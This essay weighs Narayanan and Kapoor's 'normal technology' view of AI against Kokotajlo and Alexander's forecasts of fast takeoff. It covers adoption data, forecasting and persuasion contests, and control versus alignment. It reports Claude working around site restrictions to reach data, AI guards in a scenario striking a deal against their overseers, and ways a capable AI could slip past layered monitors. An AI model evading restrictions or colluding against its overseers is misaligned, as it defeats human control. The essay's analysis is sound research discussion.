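The American Medical Association repeated its survey in January and February 2026, so readers can now see whose expectations for doctors were closer. Its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) gives these shares of doctors who use AI for each task. The 2023 figures are from Henry.

| Task | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 6% | 13% | 39% |
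| Discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes | 14% | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts and visit notes | 13% | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 8% | 12% | 28% |
| Translation | 11% | 14% | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 11% | 12% | 17% |
| **At least one use** | **38%** | **48%** | **72%** |

The Association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), put the total at 81%. But that includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The 66% in Henry's headline for 2024 also includes the 18% of doctors who were unsure that year. The list of tasks also grew from 15 to 17 in 2026, which might have raised the total a little.

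Alexander was right that the numbers would rise, and some rose very fast. The share of doctors using AI to summarise research and standards of care tripled in just over a year. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that diagnosis would lag behind paperwork. The share using AI for diagnosis is still 17%, although it rose five points over the same period, much faster than the one-point rise they had mocked. Their argument also depends on a clearer division between the two kinds of work than there is. A doctor who asks AI for the current standard of care and then treats a patient accordingly has used it in a clinical decision, even if the survey classes this as summarising.

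Some of this growth comes from chatbots made for doctors. The head of one such company claimed, according to KTVZ, that doctors who used its platform treated more than 100 million Americans in a year. That figure may overstate the chatbot's use, because it could include every patient a doctor saw that year, even if the doctor consulted the chatbot about only one.

The 2026 survey also found many of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. More than a quarter of the doctors had no AI training at all. Most (88%) said they would be more willing to adopt AI if a trusted body validated its safety and effectiveness, and more doctors ranked clear liability rules first than any other regulatory step. Yet 72% had already started using AI. Institutions seem to limit what doctors use AI for more than whether they use it.

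Doctors are only one profession, and a cautious one. Measuring how much AI has changed the economy would require repeating the 2024 estimate of work hours and making a new estimate of how much more people get done in those hours. A rise in the number of users doesn't measure either. Narayanan's World Bank slides listed surveys and economic indicators as separate measures, and only economic indicators would show that organisations had adapted.

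### Wartime factories and SpaceX

In June 2025, Narayanan told Kokotajlo that people's work was changing more slowly than predicted. Kokotajlo replied that it was changing about as fast as he had predicted. He expected the economy to look ordinary through 2027 and then to change suddenly once there was an "army of superintelligences". He based his estimate that this change would take about a year on two analogies.

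The first was the Second World War, when the United States converted car factories to build aircraft. Kokotajlo took this as an example of how fast people can transform an economy when the government clears the way. In his scenario, fear of losing to China, instead of a war, leads the president to cut regulations and set up special economic zones, where AI companies can build factories with few of the usual restrictions.

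The second was SpaceX, which he thought got things done perhaps five times faster than Boeing. In many fields, he argued, most professionals work at a similar speed, a few take half as long, and the very best take a quarter of the time. When fewer and fewer people reach each higher speed, it would be a strange coincidence if the fastest people alive were already at the limit of what is possible. AI that is better than the best people might therefore be another three to five times faster. If the wartime conversion took around three years, a speedup of that size would shorten it to between seven months and a year.

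Narayanan extended his objection about AI research, that speeding up one step leaves the others as bottlenecks, to the whole economy. He argued that the slowest task holds back each job, and the least productive sector holds back all the others. He also saw a tension in Kokotajlo's position, which allowed that AI might be only slightly better than the best people at many tasks but also held that it would be far faster than they are.

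Kokotajlo accepted that the gains would differ between fields, and that the world's best plumber might be only twice as fast as an ordinary one. But he had chosen SpaceX because it had faced the bottlenecks too. It had to buy equipment, install it and fix assembly lines that didn't work the first time, and it was still much faster overall.

This answer has some merit, since a comparison of whole companies does include the slow steps. But the factor of five was only his impression, and SpaceX is the most successful company in an industry with a handful of customers, so its speed is weak evidence of how fast hospitals or courts could move. The wartime analogy has a similar weakness, because the government was buying the aircraft and could order factories to make them, so it could skip most of Narayanan and Kapoor's third and fourth stages.

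Narayanan also replied that nobody has to behave as if there were a war. He agreed that if a country suspended civil liberties and reorganised its economy around AI, things could go very differently from what he expected. He worried that *AI 2027* would encourage this by convincing each side that the other was about to do it. Kokotajlo said this was his "number one concern" about the scenario too. In the part of the debate about 2030, which Bankless also released, Kokotajlo conceded that if the government refused to create the zones and regulated the companies instead, the transformation would take longer than a year and be much more gradual. His one-year figure depends heavily on whether governments would give AI that much power, which is a separate dispute.

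Lifland had relied on the same zones a month earlier, when he debated Kapoor. According to dkalish, Lifland granted that Kapoor's slower path was plausible but thought a faster one much more likely. Kapoor expected many jobs to turn into monitoring and checking AI. Lifland thought this would last only until AI became better at checking too. Kapoor and Kokotajlo still disagreed when they appeared together on stage for Hard Fork in June 2026, with Kapoor expecting ordinary diffusion and Kokotajlo expecting an imminent, unprecedented acceleration.

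### Forecasts of social change

Kokotajlo told Narayanan that by 2030 the world would probably be "utterly radically transformed", with zones full of new mines, factories and data centres that could keep growing without people. He could also imagine being wrong, because if AI never took over AI research, the current wave might fade and leave many useful applications. Narayanan expected AI to transform some jobs radically by 2030, but to automate most of them gradually, task by task, without large-scale replacement of workers. He thought schools, art and personal relationships would change sooner than the economy, because people can start using AI in their private lives without waiting for an employer.

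In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast that made him well known among people who worry about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor called its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but wrote that its predictions about society had mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and that Kokotajlo had conceded this in a podcast discussion with one of them. They concluded that social effects are much harder to predict than technical progress. Chatbot companions surprised most observers, as did chatbots that fed users' delusions by flattering them, while the wave of AI election manipulation that many people had predicted had not arrived.

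That is a reason to trust Kokotajlo more about when AI will automate research than about what would happen to the economy a year later. It should also make Narayanan and Kapoor less sure that society will take decades to change, since that is also a social forecast.

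## Whether AI can far surpass people, and whether that gives it power

Kokotajlo's one-year transformation would need AI that is much better than the best people at most work, and governments willing to put it in charge of factories. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will get that far ahead of people in most of the work that matters. They also think people could refuse to give it such authority even if it did.

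### Chess and writing

Narayanan told Kokotajlo on the Limitless Podcast in June 2025 that most tasks "are like writing and not like chess". A chess player is limited mainly by how many moves he can calculate in the time allowed, so a faster machine wins. Writers have other limits. Readers disagree about what good writing is, nobody can write well about things they don't know, and Narayanan thinks there is a limit to how persuasive a text can be. A million copies of an AI system, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, would run into the same limits.

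He and Kapoor argue this more formally in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, saying that in many fields much of the error in people's work is *irreducible* because it comes from chance, which skill can't remove. They think people already perform close to the limit this sets. For the few tasks that need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts, and people keep control of the whole.

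Forecasting is a good example, because it has a simple measure of error. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Suppose the best possible estimate, given everything anyone could know beforehand, is *p*, and a forecaster says *q*. Then:

expected score = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

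No forecaster can reduce the first part. If *p* is 70%, a perfect forecaster can expect a score of 0.21, and one who says 60% can expect 0.22. The error of ten percentage points adds only 0.01, much less than the 0.21 due to chance.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't make this calculation, which also exposes a weakness in their claim, because the value of *p* depends on what a forecaster can find out. Suppose more research would reveal that half of these 70% events are really 90% likely and the other half only 50% likely. A forecaster who could tell the two groups apart would expect a score of 0.17. An AI system that reads far more than people can might therefore beat a limit that looks fixed to people.

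### Two definitions of superintelligence

Kokotajlo and Narayanan were partly arguing about different things. On the podcast, Kokotajlo said that even a slight lead over the best people at every relevant cognitive task would count as superintelligence, so a hard limit on how good writing can get would not rule out superintelligence. Narayanan asked why such a small lead should multiply economic output by ten, when nobody would expect that if people got a little better at their jobs. He would not call AI superintelligent for slightly outperforming people at most tasks. Kokotajlo replied that he had said *all* relevant tasks and the *best* people, and that those tasks include pursuing a goal independently in the world.

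In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that intelligence is not well defined across species and that nobody can measure it on a single scale. Alexander, replying for the AI Futures Project, cited a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, which uses similar reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Such reasoning raises questions like whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, whether a hot-air balloon has a negative size if size means weight, and whether a person standing on a train is larger than either alone.

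Alexander compared intelligence to size. A jumbo jet is larger than a human, and he thought Mozart was definitely smarter than a tree shrew, even though nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein. He argued that anyone who ignored the difference between Mozart and the shrew would make bad predictions about both.

The parody is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence is incoherent because intelligence is hard to measure. It is less effective against the rest of the essay, because Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to discuss power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They write that modern people are already "superintelligent" by that measure compared with their ancestors, who had much the same biology but lacked modern knowledge and tools.

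### Where the human limit is

Alexander accepted that some error is irreducible but saw no reason to put the limit at the human level. He argued that there is no single human level, since the best person in a village is worse than the best in a city, who is worse than the best in the world, and someone always breaks the record eventually. He compared treating the current record as the limit to learning that the fastest human runs 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light.

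Alexander illustrated this with the history of forecasting. A writer in 1980 would have named professional pundits as the limit of forecasting skill. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did better, and around 2015 the forecasting site Metaculus found better ways of weighting a crowd's predictions. Alexander conceded that Narayanan and Kapoor had chosen their example well, and that forecasting might not have much room left for improvement.

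Kokotajlo had drawn the same conclusion from SpaceX's lead over Boeing, but he said that if the best performers in a field were bunched together, he would take that as a sign that they were getting close to a limit.

How far AI can surpass people should vary by field. *ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, gives the example of predicting protein shapes, where people had levelled off at about 40% accuracy before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. The 2026 proofs suggest that mathematicians were not near a limit either.

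Narayanan and Kapoor replied in AI as Normal Technology that Alexander had attacked a biological claim they never made. He had written that there was no reason for evolution on the African savanna to have produced the best possible forecasters. But a section of their essay was titled "Human Ability Is Not Constrained by Biology", and by human ability they mean what people can do with their tools, including AI. They added that irreducible error isn't fixed, since better polls reduce it. They claimed only that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't benefit from huge amounts of computation, so trained teams with fairly simple tools can achieve almost the best possible accuracy.

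They are right about the savanna, but Alexander had also written about tools. As *ai is not normal technology* points out, their definition of "people" as people using AI guarantees that people win, because every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in people.

Chess suggests a fair test for other fields, which is whether a person with AI does better than the same AI alone. After Deep Blue beat him, Kasparov promoted teams of one person and one computer, and argued for years that they could beat the strongest computer playing alone. According to the LessWrong post, the person had become useless by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that a person in such a team can hardly do better than defer to the machine.

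### Forecasting against the bots

Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. The first is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They admitted that the prediction needed careful wording, because they hadn't decided how much to allow for minor human failings such as poor calibration, meaning probabilities that are consistently too high or too low.

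When they published this in April 2025, people were well ahead of bots at forecasting. Metaculus runs a regular contest between a team of ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, and a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' score against the Pros for six seasons, with zero meaning a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score | Clear win for the Pros? |
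|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Last summer the Pros led the bots by a quarter of a point per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot. Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

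*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports similar results. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench. Earlier in the year, the institute had projected parity for mid-2027. In late August, bots held five of the top ten places in a public Metaculus tournament, including first. De Neufville, a forecaster, works with a company that makes one of these bots, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

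Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, went further on weaker evidence. He had met one startup founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and another who said his was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believed them. Even if the first story is true, it could be luck. A gambler making fair bets has up to a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million, so if a few hundred thousand people tried, several could succeed, and they would be the ones talking about it at conferences.

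AI has caught up very quickly, but Narayanan and Kapoor said only that it would not get meaningfully ahead, and so far it hasn't. If people are near the limit, the bots should stop improving at about their current level. If Alexander is right, they will pass the Pros and keep improving. Two seasons of results close to zero can't distinguish these possibilities, though another year of contests probably could.

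It also matters whether the Pros had AI help. De Neufville says that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and add to their own analysis, so some of the ten probably did. If so, people using AI only tied with AI working alone, as would have happened in chess shortly before people stopped being useful. If the Pros worked without AI, the result is much better for Narayanan and Kapoor, because AI help should then put people ahead. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Schoenegger, Tetlock and colleagues in which help from a language model improved human forecasts by 23%. But the bots of 2024 were much worse forecasters than those of 2026, so people may no longer add as much.

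There is also reason to expect the bots to pull ahead. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) suggests that language models may have a structural advantage in forecasting, since they can take in material on thousands of topics and update quickly when something changes. De Neufville now thinks human forecasters often rely on judgement because proper analysis would take too long. He says a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, his company's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from the election board's PDFs. Narayanan and Kapoor thought speed hardly mattered in forecasting, but it could give AI the kind of extra information that lowers the best possible score.

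### Persuasion

Their second prediction is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their self-interest. They stressed self-interest because in most persuasion experiments, subjects have nothing to lose by being persuaded. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, for example, researchers asked some people only whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI. The AI tried to persuade others to give a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity anyway. Neither result is much evidence of whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

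*ai is not normal technology* calls this prediction already false, citing a 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues. In the experiment, 900 people debated social and political questions online, one-to-one, against either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal details about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was the more persuasive debater in 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Without those details, it did about as well as a person. The advantage with personal details is real, but the participants lost nothing by changing their minds, so the experiment doesn't test the prediction.

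Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues came closer to a test in the same year. They paid people to answer quiz questions correctly while a persuader tried to talk them into a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person, who earned a bonus for succeeding. Claude succeeded more often, by about eight percentage points overall. It was also better than people at persuading quiz-takers to choose wrong answers, which cost the quiz-takers money.

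That result counts against Narayanan and Kapoor, and the model is now old. They could reply that the sums were small and the human persuaders were ordinary participants, not trained teams. A con artist or a cult recruiter would be a more suitable opponent, but ethics boards are unlikely to approve that experiment.

The LessWrong post also mentions suicides that people have linked to chatbots, and a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II, possibly with encouragement from a chatbot. People also talk each other into terrible things, so a list of cases can't show whether AI is better at it. Still, these cases show that AI can do harm without being better than a skilled manipulator, because it can talk to millions of people at once.

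### Capability and permission

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They describe the feared catastrophe in two steps: AI gains power as it becomes more capable, and people then lose control of it. They say people who worry about superintelligence have mostly given up on preventing the first step and instead try to make sure AI will use its power well. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent AI from gaining that power.

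Narayanan told Kokotajlo that hospitals, banks, schools, law firms and government agencies, rather than AI companies, decide what an AI system may do in their own work. He thinks they can restrict it tightly whatever its makers want. He said that if people ever give AI legal authority or let it own wealth, "we've already lost", even if no catastrophe follows.

By October 2026 this distinction had become the most prominent part of Narayanan's case. The Ezra Klein Show titled its interview with him "Intelligence Isn't Power". Klein introduced it by asking whether AI is a kind of "alien mind", a new species for which history is no guide, or is similar enough to earlier revolutionary technologies that people already have a road map for it. Narayanan was there to argue for the second view.

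*ai is not normal technology* had already answered the slogan. It starts from an essay in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that the most powerful people in the world are not the smartest. The post accepts this but points out that powerful people hire the smartest ones. It argues that intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient, because a person also needs courage and goals. According to the post, AI doesn't need courage, its users will give it goals, and it can hire people and other AI systems.

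That objection is reasonable as a reply to the slogan, but less so as a reply to Narayanan's position. An AI system can hire people only if somebody has given it a bank account or it can get one without permission, and he is relying on safeguards to stop it from getting one without permission.

### The alien colony

Kokotajlo agreed that capability and power are separate in principle, and that a civilisation which has to rely on its superintelligences having good values has already made a serious mistake. But he expected AI to get the power soon after it got the capabilities.

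Kokotajlo asked Narayanan to imagine that a million aliens land on Earth, each slightly better than the best humans at everything. They found a colony, which becomes very productive and probably strong militarily. Then people notice that its population doubles every six months. He said the aliens would outnumber humanity in a few years.

At that rate, a million aliens would take 13 doublings, or six and a half years, to become eight billion. After two years there would be only 16 million. But 16 million workers who are all better than the best human would matter a great deal, and Kokotajlo expected AI to be far better than people at many things, not just slightly better at all of them.

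Narayanan said this helped him see exactly where he disagreed. He called the colony and its growth "a choice", which he thought people would not make. Somebody would have to let whole groups of AI systems operate unsupervised and give them control over resources. He also said it was dangerous to talk of humans against AI, because this assumes that all AI systems would work together towards one goal, when people could design them to guard against each other.

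Kokotajlo had anticipated part of this. He thought people would naturally unite against real aliens and hesitate to let them run the US military, but then recalled that colonised peoples had often failed to unite against the newcomers. He expected even less resistance to AI, because the companies would tell everyone, including themselves, that it was only doing what people wanted.

### China

Kokotajlo thought people would make the choice anyway, mainly because of rivalry with China. A company with superintelligent AI would tell the government that China was building its own and would release it into its economy and armed forces. He pictured Narayanan in 2028, writing op-eds against giving these systems so much responsibility while the president and other powerful people shouted him down with "we have to beat China". He told Narayanan it "feels like a political fight that you're going to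 lose". Kokotajlo didn't want him to lose, but thought people should intervene before anyone built such systems. He said that by the time of that fight, he himself would probably give up and spend time with his family.

Narayanan was more hopeful about the politics. Americans are more worried than excited about AI, and he thought a partnership between big technology companies and an authoritarian government would provoke a large public backlash. He said people should start preparing for that backlash now. He also expected AI without oversight to bring only slight gains in most industries, so he thought few organisations would take big risks to get them.

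This last argument depends on his claim that most tasks are like writing. If AI is slightly better than a law firm's staff, the firm can easily insist on supervising it. If it is five times better, a firm or country that insists on supervision may fall behind one that doesn't. The size of AI's lead therefore largely determines how hard it is to withhold power from it, although Narayanan and Kapoor present capability and power as separate questions.

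Their essay argues against an international race on the grounds that most accidents from a country's careless use of AI will happen at home. They compare this to nuclear power, which many countries held back because of local safety fears, and which never had a race like the one over nuclear weapons. In April 2025 they saw intense competition between the US and China to develop models, but no matching rush to use them recklessly.

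However, the essay leaves out military AI on the grounds that it needs deeper analysis. This is a serious omission in a reply to Kokotajlo, whose scenario depends on governments' fear of losing a military advantage. *ai is not normal technology* notes that the Pentagon has since requested unrestricted access to Anthropic's best model for "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon had to ask, so people were still deciding what the model could do, but the demand for fewer limits came from the government, as Kokotajlo expected.

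### A prophecy that might fulfil itself

Narayanan feared that *AI 2027* could help bring about this race. He pointed out that rivals have always feared each other in this way, with or without AI, and that diplomacy exists to calm those fears.

Kokotajlo shared the worry, and told Narayanan that if he regrets *AI 2027* on his deathbed, this will probably be why. He had published it as a gamble. He said the leading AI companies were already aiming for something like his scenario and had the money and lobbyists to pursue it. If he didn't bring up China, they would within a year or so, once they had automated their research and wanted the government to cut red tape. He guessed that the scenario would encourage the race a little and do more to alert people who might stop it, but he was not confident of either.

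Nobody can observe what governments would have believed without *AI 2027*, so it is hard to know whether publishing it was worth the risk. Kokotajlo's defence is strongest if the companies would have made the same argument without him, and they had strong reasons to. But a warning from someone who gave up millions of dollars to criticise OpenAI is more believable than a sales pitch from OpenAI, and an official who wanted a race could quote it for that reason.

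## Whether safety must come from alignment or from outside safeguards

Kokotajlo expects governments and companies to give AI a great deal of power, so he thinks much will depend on the AI's goals. Narayanan thinks people should never let that happen. They first argued about this in November 2024, when Undark's host asked whether alignment matters little before AGI and much more afterwards. Kokotajlo said it does, but Narayanan said that if people are ever "relying on alignment to keep us safe", they have already lost, even after AGI.

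Kokotajlo liked this answer. He wondered whether two years at OpenAI had "gaslit" him, and whether he should expect higher standards of safety.

Kokotajlo and Narayanan agreed less than it seemed. Kokotajlo meant that good training shouldn't be the only reason for confidence. In the plan he described, a company trains a superintelligence in a certain way, concludes that it has the right goals and releases it into the world. He said it would be nice to have some further reason to think this was fine, but he didn't suggest one. Narayanan meant that nobody should build a system whose goals matter that much. He said superintelligence "already presumes a loss of control", so if people limit AI's autonomy from outside, no system will reach that level.

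Narayanan's claim is partly true by definition. If a system counts as superintelligent only once people have lost control of it, no controlled system is superintelligent, however capable it is. Kokotajlo defines superintelligence by what a system can do, so he still has to ask how long people could control such a system.

His own forecasts are a good reason to want outside safeguards. He guessed that researchers would need about ten more years, at the current pace of interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained network), before they could tell what a network was thinking. If AGI arrives at the end of 2027, as he thought it might, and interpretability doesn't speed up, people will have AGI for about seven years before they can check its goals by looking inside it.

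### Locks and permissions

Narayanan argues for outside safeguards by comparing AI systems to people. Nobody can see inside a stranger's brain either, and some strangers mean harm, so societies rely on outside protections. Undark's host gave the example of locks on doors.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest equivalent safeguards for AI. Auditors can test a system before its release and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring can alert a person when the system behaves unexpectedly. Developers can also follow the security principle of *least privilege*, which means giving a program only the access it needs for its task. Narayanan and Kapoor credit alignment with making chatbots less offensive and therefore easier to sell, but they call it unrealistic to judge safety research by whether it can guarantee that a superintelligence shares human values.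 They think researchers already have plenty of good ideas for making accidents less likely.

They also expect organisations to try a system on less critical work before trusting it with important decisions. A system that took its instructions too literally would fail these early trials. In his reply for the AI Futures Project, Alexander again cited Grok's "MechaHitler" episode. Grok's makers had told it to avoid political correctness, and he would have expected them to check how literally it would take this before releasing it.

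Locks work partly because most people aren't burglars, and because burglars are no cleverer than the locksmiths and police who oppose them. Burglars also differ from one another, whereas a company might run a million copies of the same model, all with the same flaw. Narayanan suggested that AI systems could guard against each other, but Alexander objected that this fails if the guards are misaligned too. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems are supposed to defend their countries against each other, but they make a deal instead.

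He allowed that a defence might be possible if only some of the systems were misaligned. But a guard clever enough to supervise a superintelligence might be able to make deals, unlike a simple guard such as a spam filter, and Narayanan's plan would then need some alignment.

### The phishing email

Narayanan and Kapoor make their most detailed argument against relying on alignment in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, March 2024). The argument is about misuse, meaning harm that people do with AI on purpose or through carelessness. Their example is phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful file or website. Such an email might tell an employee that a deadline is close and ask her to open the attachment. Nothing in the email is malicious, and the model that writes it doesn't have the attachment, so it can't distinguish a criminal's request from a manager's. The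 only way to be sure that a model never helps with phishing is to make it refuse to write emails.

Narayanan and Kapoor saw the same problem in biology, where most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about bioengineering in general. A model that refused to state falsehoods could still help with disinformation, because misleading stories can be true. They cited research in which true but misleading stories on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

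Their later essay argues that giving the model more context would make things worse, because the model might need extensive access to a user's private information to judge what that person intends. That access would break the principle of least privilege and give attackers a new way to get at the information.

They would rather put the defences where the attack arrives. Email scanners can catch suspicious messages, browsers can block dangerous websites, and employers can train their staff. AI companies can also review all of an account's requests, which together reveal more about the user's purpose than any single request.

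Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safeguards belong inside the model and others around it, and that blanket statements don't help anyone choose between them. The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor had already granted exceptions. For example, they wanted models to refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used.

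The argument about context has also become weaker. Many AI agents in 2026 can read their users' email and browse the web, so they often have the information that the model in the phishing example lacked. Narayanan and Kapoor can say that giving agents this access is bad design, but many users evidently want it.

Kokotajlo fears a model with harmful aims of its own, which has little to do with the phishing example, where the model does what it is told and the user is the criminal. A model with harmful aims wouldn't need more context to identify them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that their argument was mainly about misuse and applied less strongly to other failures, such as accidents. Least privilege applies to both problems, because a system without access to a bank account can't empty it, whether the harmful aim is the user's or its own.

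### Defences across society

Narayanan and Kapoor developed their alternative in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They were answering Thompson, who had accepted their view of AI's effect on jobs but not of its risks. They argued for *resilience*, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. This would mean helping schools and hospitals find weaknesses in their computer systems, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

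Their main evidence came from computer security. Automated tools have for years been better than unaided people at finding certain software flaws. Anyone can download these tools, including attackers, but they became an important part of defence because defenders had better access to their own systems and could fix the flaws they found.

Narayanan and Kapoor made large concessions in the same essay. They wrote that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so the slow diffusion they expect in the economy offers no protection against misuse. They did not think the transition would be smooth by default, and said hospitals, power grids and other poorly defended systems would be at real risk. They also thought the US government was bad at the coordinated policymaking that resilience requires. If they are right, much of the protection they want to rely on doesn't exist yet.

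### An opponent like the Mossad

Alexander agreed that outside safeguards, which he called control, are an important part of a safety plan. In the ending of *AI 2027* in which people survive, a mediocre control system helps give them time to find something better. He thought control might even work indefinitely if AI never became very intelligent or independent, but he doubted that AI would stay that limited.

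To explain what would change, Alexander borrowed a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided people's possible enemies into the Mossad (Israel's foreign intelligence agency) and everybody else. A good password will probably keep everybody else out, but nothing will stop the Mossad. Alexander compared Narayanan and Kapoor's strategy to relying on https, the encryption that ordinary websites use, and his own to keeping the Mossad from wanting to kill him.

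Alexander's joke rests on an argument that ordinary security depends on three assumptions: people can trust some of their tools, most attackers have far fewer resources than a government, and even a hacker who escapes punishment can't abolish the laws against hacking. He thought a hostile superintelligence would break all three. Spy agencies already can't count on them, so they care a great deal about loyalty. However good its computer security is, the CIA still has to worry that an employee works for Russia.

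This example supports Narayanan's position more than Alexander intended. The CIA can't read its employees' minds, so it vets them and also restricts what each can see. But its employees are about as clever as the colleagues who watch them, and someone far cleverer than all the others would be much harder to restrict.

Suppose that three safeguards each miss one harmful action in ten. If their misses are unrelated, only one harmful action in 1,000 gets past all three. That is a good reason to use several safeguards against accidents, which are unplanned. But a capable opponent can search for an action that all three miss and then repeat it, so adding safeguards helps much less.

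The two sides therefore mostly agree about what would keep AI safe at a given level of capability. Even Narayanan would worry if very powerful AI arrived before research on control had caught up. Most of their dispute over safeguards comes from disagreement about how capable AI will become, and how soon.

### What happened in October 2026

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. Claude had submitted a sensitive form when it should not have and worked around restrictions to reach data it wasn't supposed to have. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and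 September. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations.

Narayanan could fairly cite this response. Claude's training had not made it behave as Anthropic wanted, and the company fixed the immediate problem by limiting Claude's access, without having to understand its motives.

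Alexander could just as fairly cite the same behaviour for his side. Locks work largely because most people who find a door locked go away. Claude instead looked for another way to finish its task, although nothing in the report suggests that it meant any harm. Cutting off the web is also much easier in a test than in a product, since an assistant needs the web for tasks such as booking flights.

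The other report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* pointed out that the company had called it very low in February. To support its August rating, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be good at causing harm unnoticed, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe anyway.

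On 20 October, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

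The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing from it.

Narayanan can cite this as evidence that alignment is still unreliable, but not that outside safeguards are enough. Both sides had already agreed in their joint statement that nobody has solved alignment. Anthropic thought its safeguards were "likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it knew about the misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to if a model was misaligned in all circumstances and nobody knew, which is the case that worries Alexander most. Safeguards can also fail because nobody turns them on. According to The Next Web, Anthropic left its filters against biological weapons off in its contractors' chats for eleven months.

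Kokotajlo and Alexander can conclude from it that the risk is low for a reason they expect to disappear. But safeguards may improve along with the models, so it doesn't show that they will fail once that reason is gone. In November, METR reviewed the risks from automated AI research with much more access to Anthropic's data, and again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low.

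If limited capability is the main protection, people need to notice when AI becomes too capable for it to hold. Jurkovic and colleagues weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A month later, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the capabilities AI needs for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

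## Whether estimates of extinction risk should guide policy

Anthropic and METR both described the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models as low. Many people who work on AI safety would rather give a percentage, and some cite such percentages when urging governments to act. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments should not rely on these percentages in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology in July 2024.

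They didn't object to people making these forecasts or to companies using them. But they thought a government owes people reasons when it restricts what they may do, and that an estimate made without a method is not a reason. They argued that if the two of them announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence.

### What would make a number believable

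In their view, a forecaster can convince a sceptic with similar past events, a reliable model or a good track record, and none of these is available for extinction caused by AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a *reference class*. Tetlock, who identified the superforecasters, extends the method to unusual political events. He would compare a Greek exit from the euro with other failed negotiations, or with other countries' withdrawals from treaties. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that none of these helps anyone estimate how likely people are to build superintelligence or lose control of it. The blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line of deaths caused by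 AI would rest on very few deaths, and would describe today's AI instead of the future AI that people fear.

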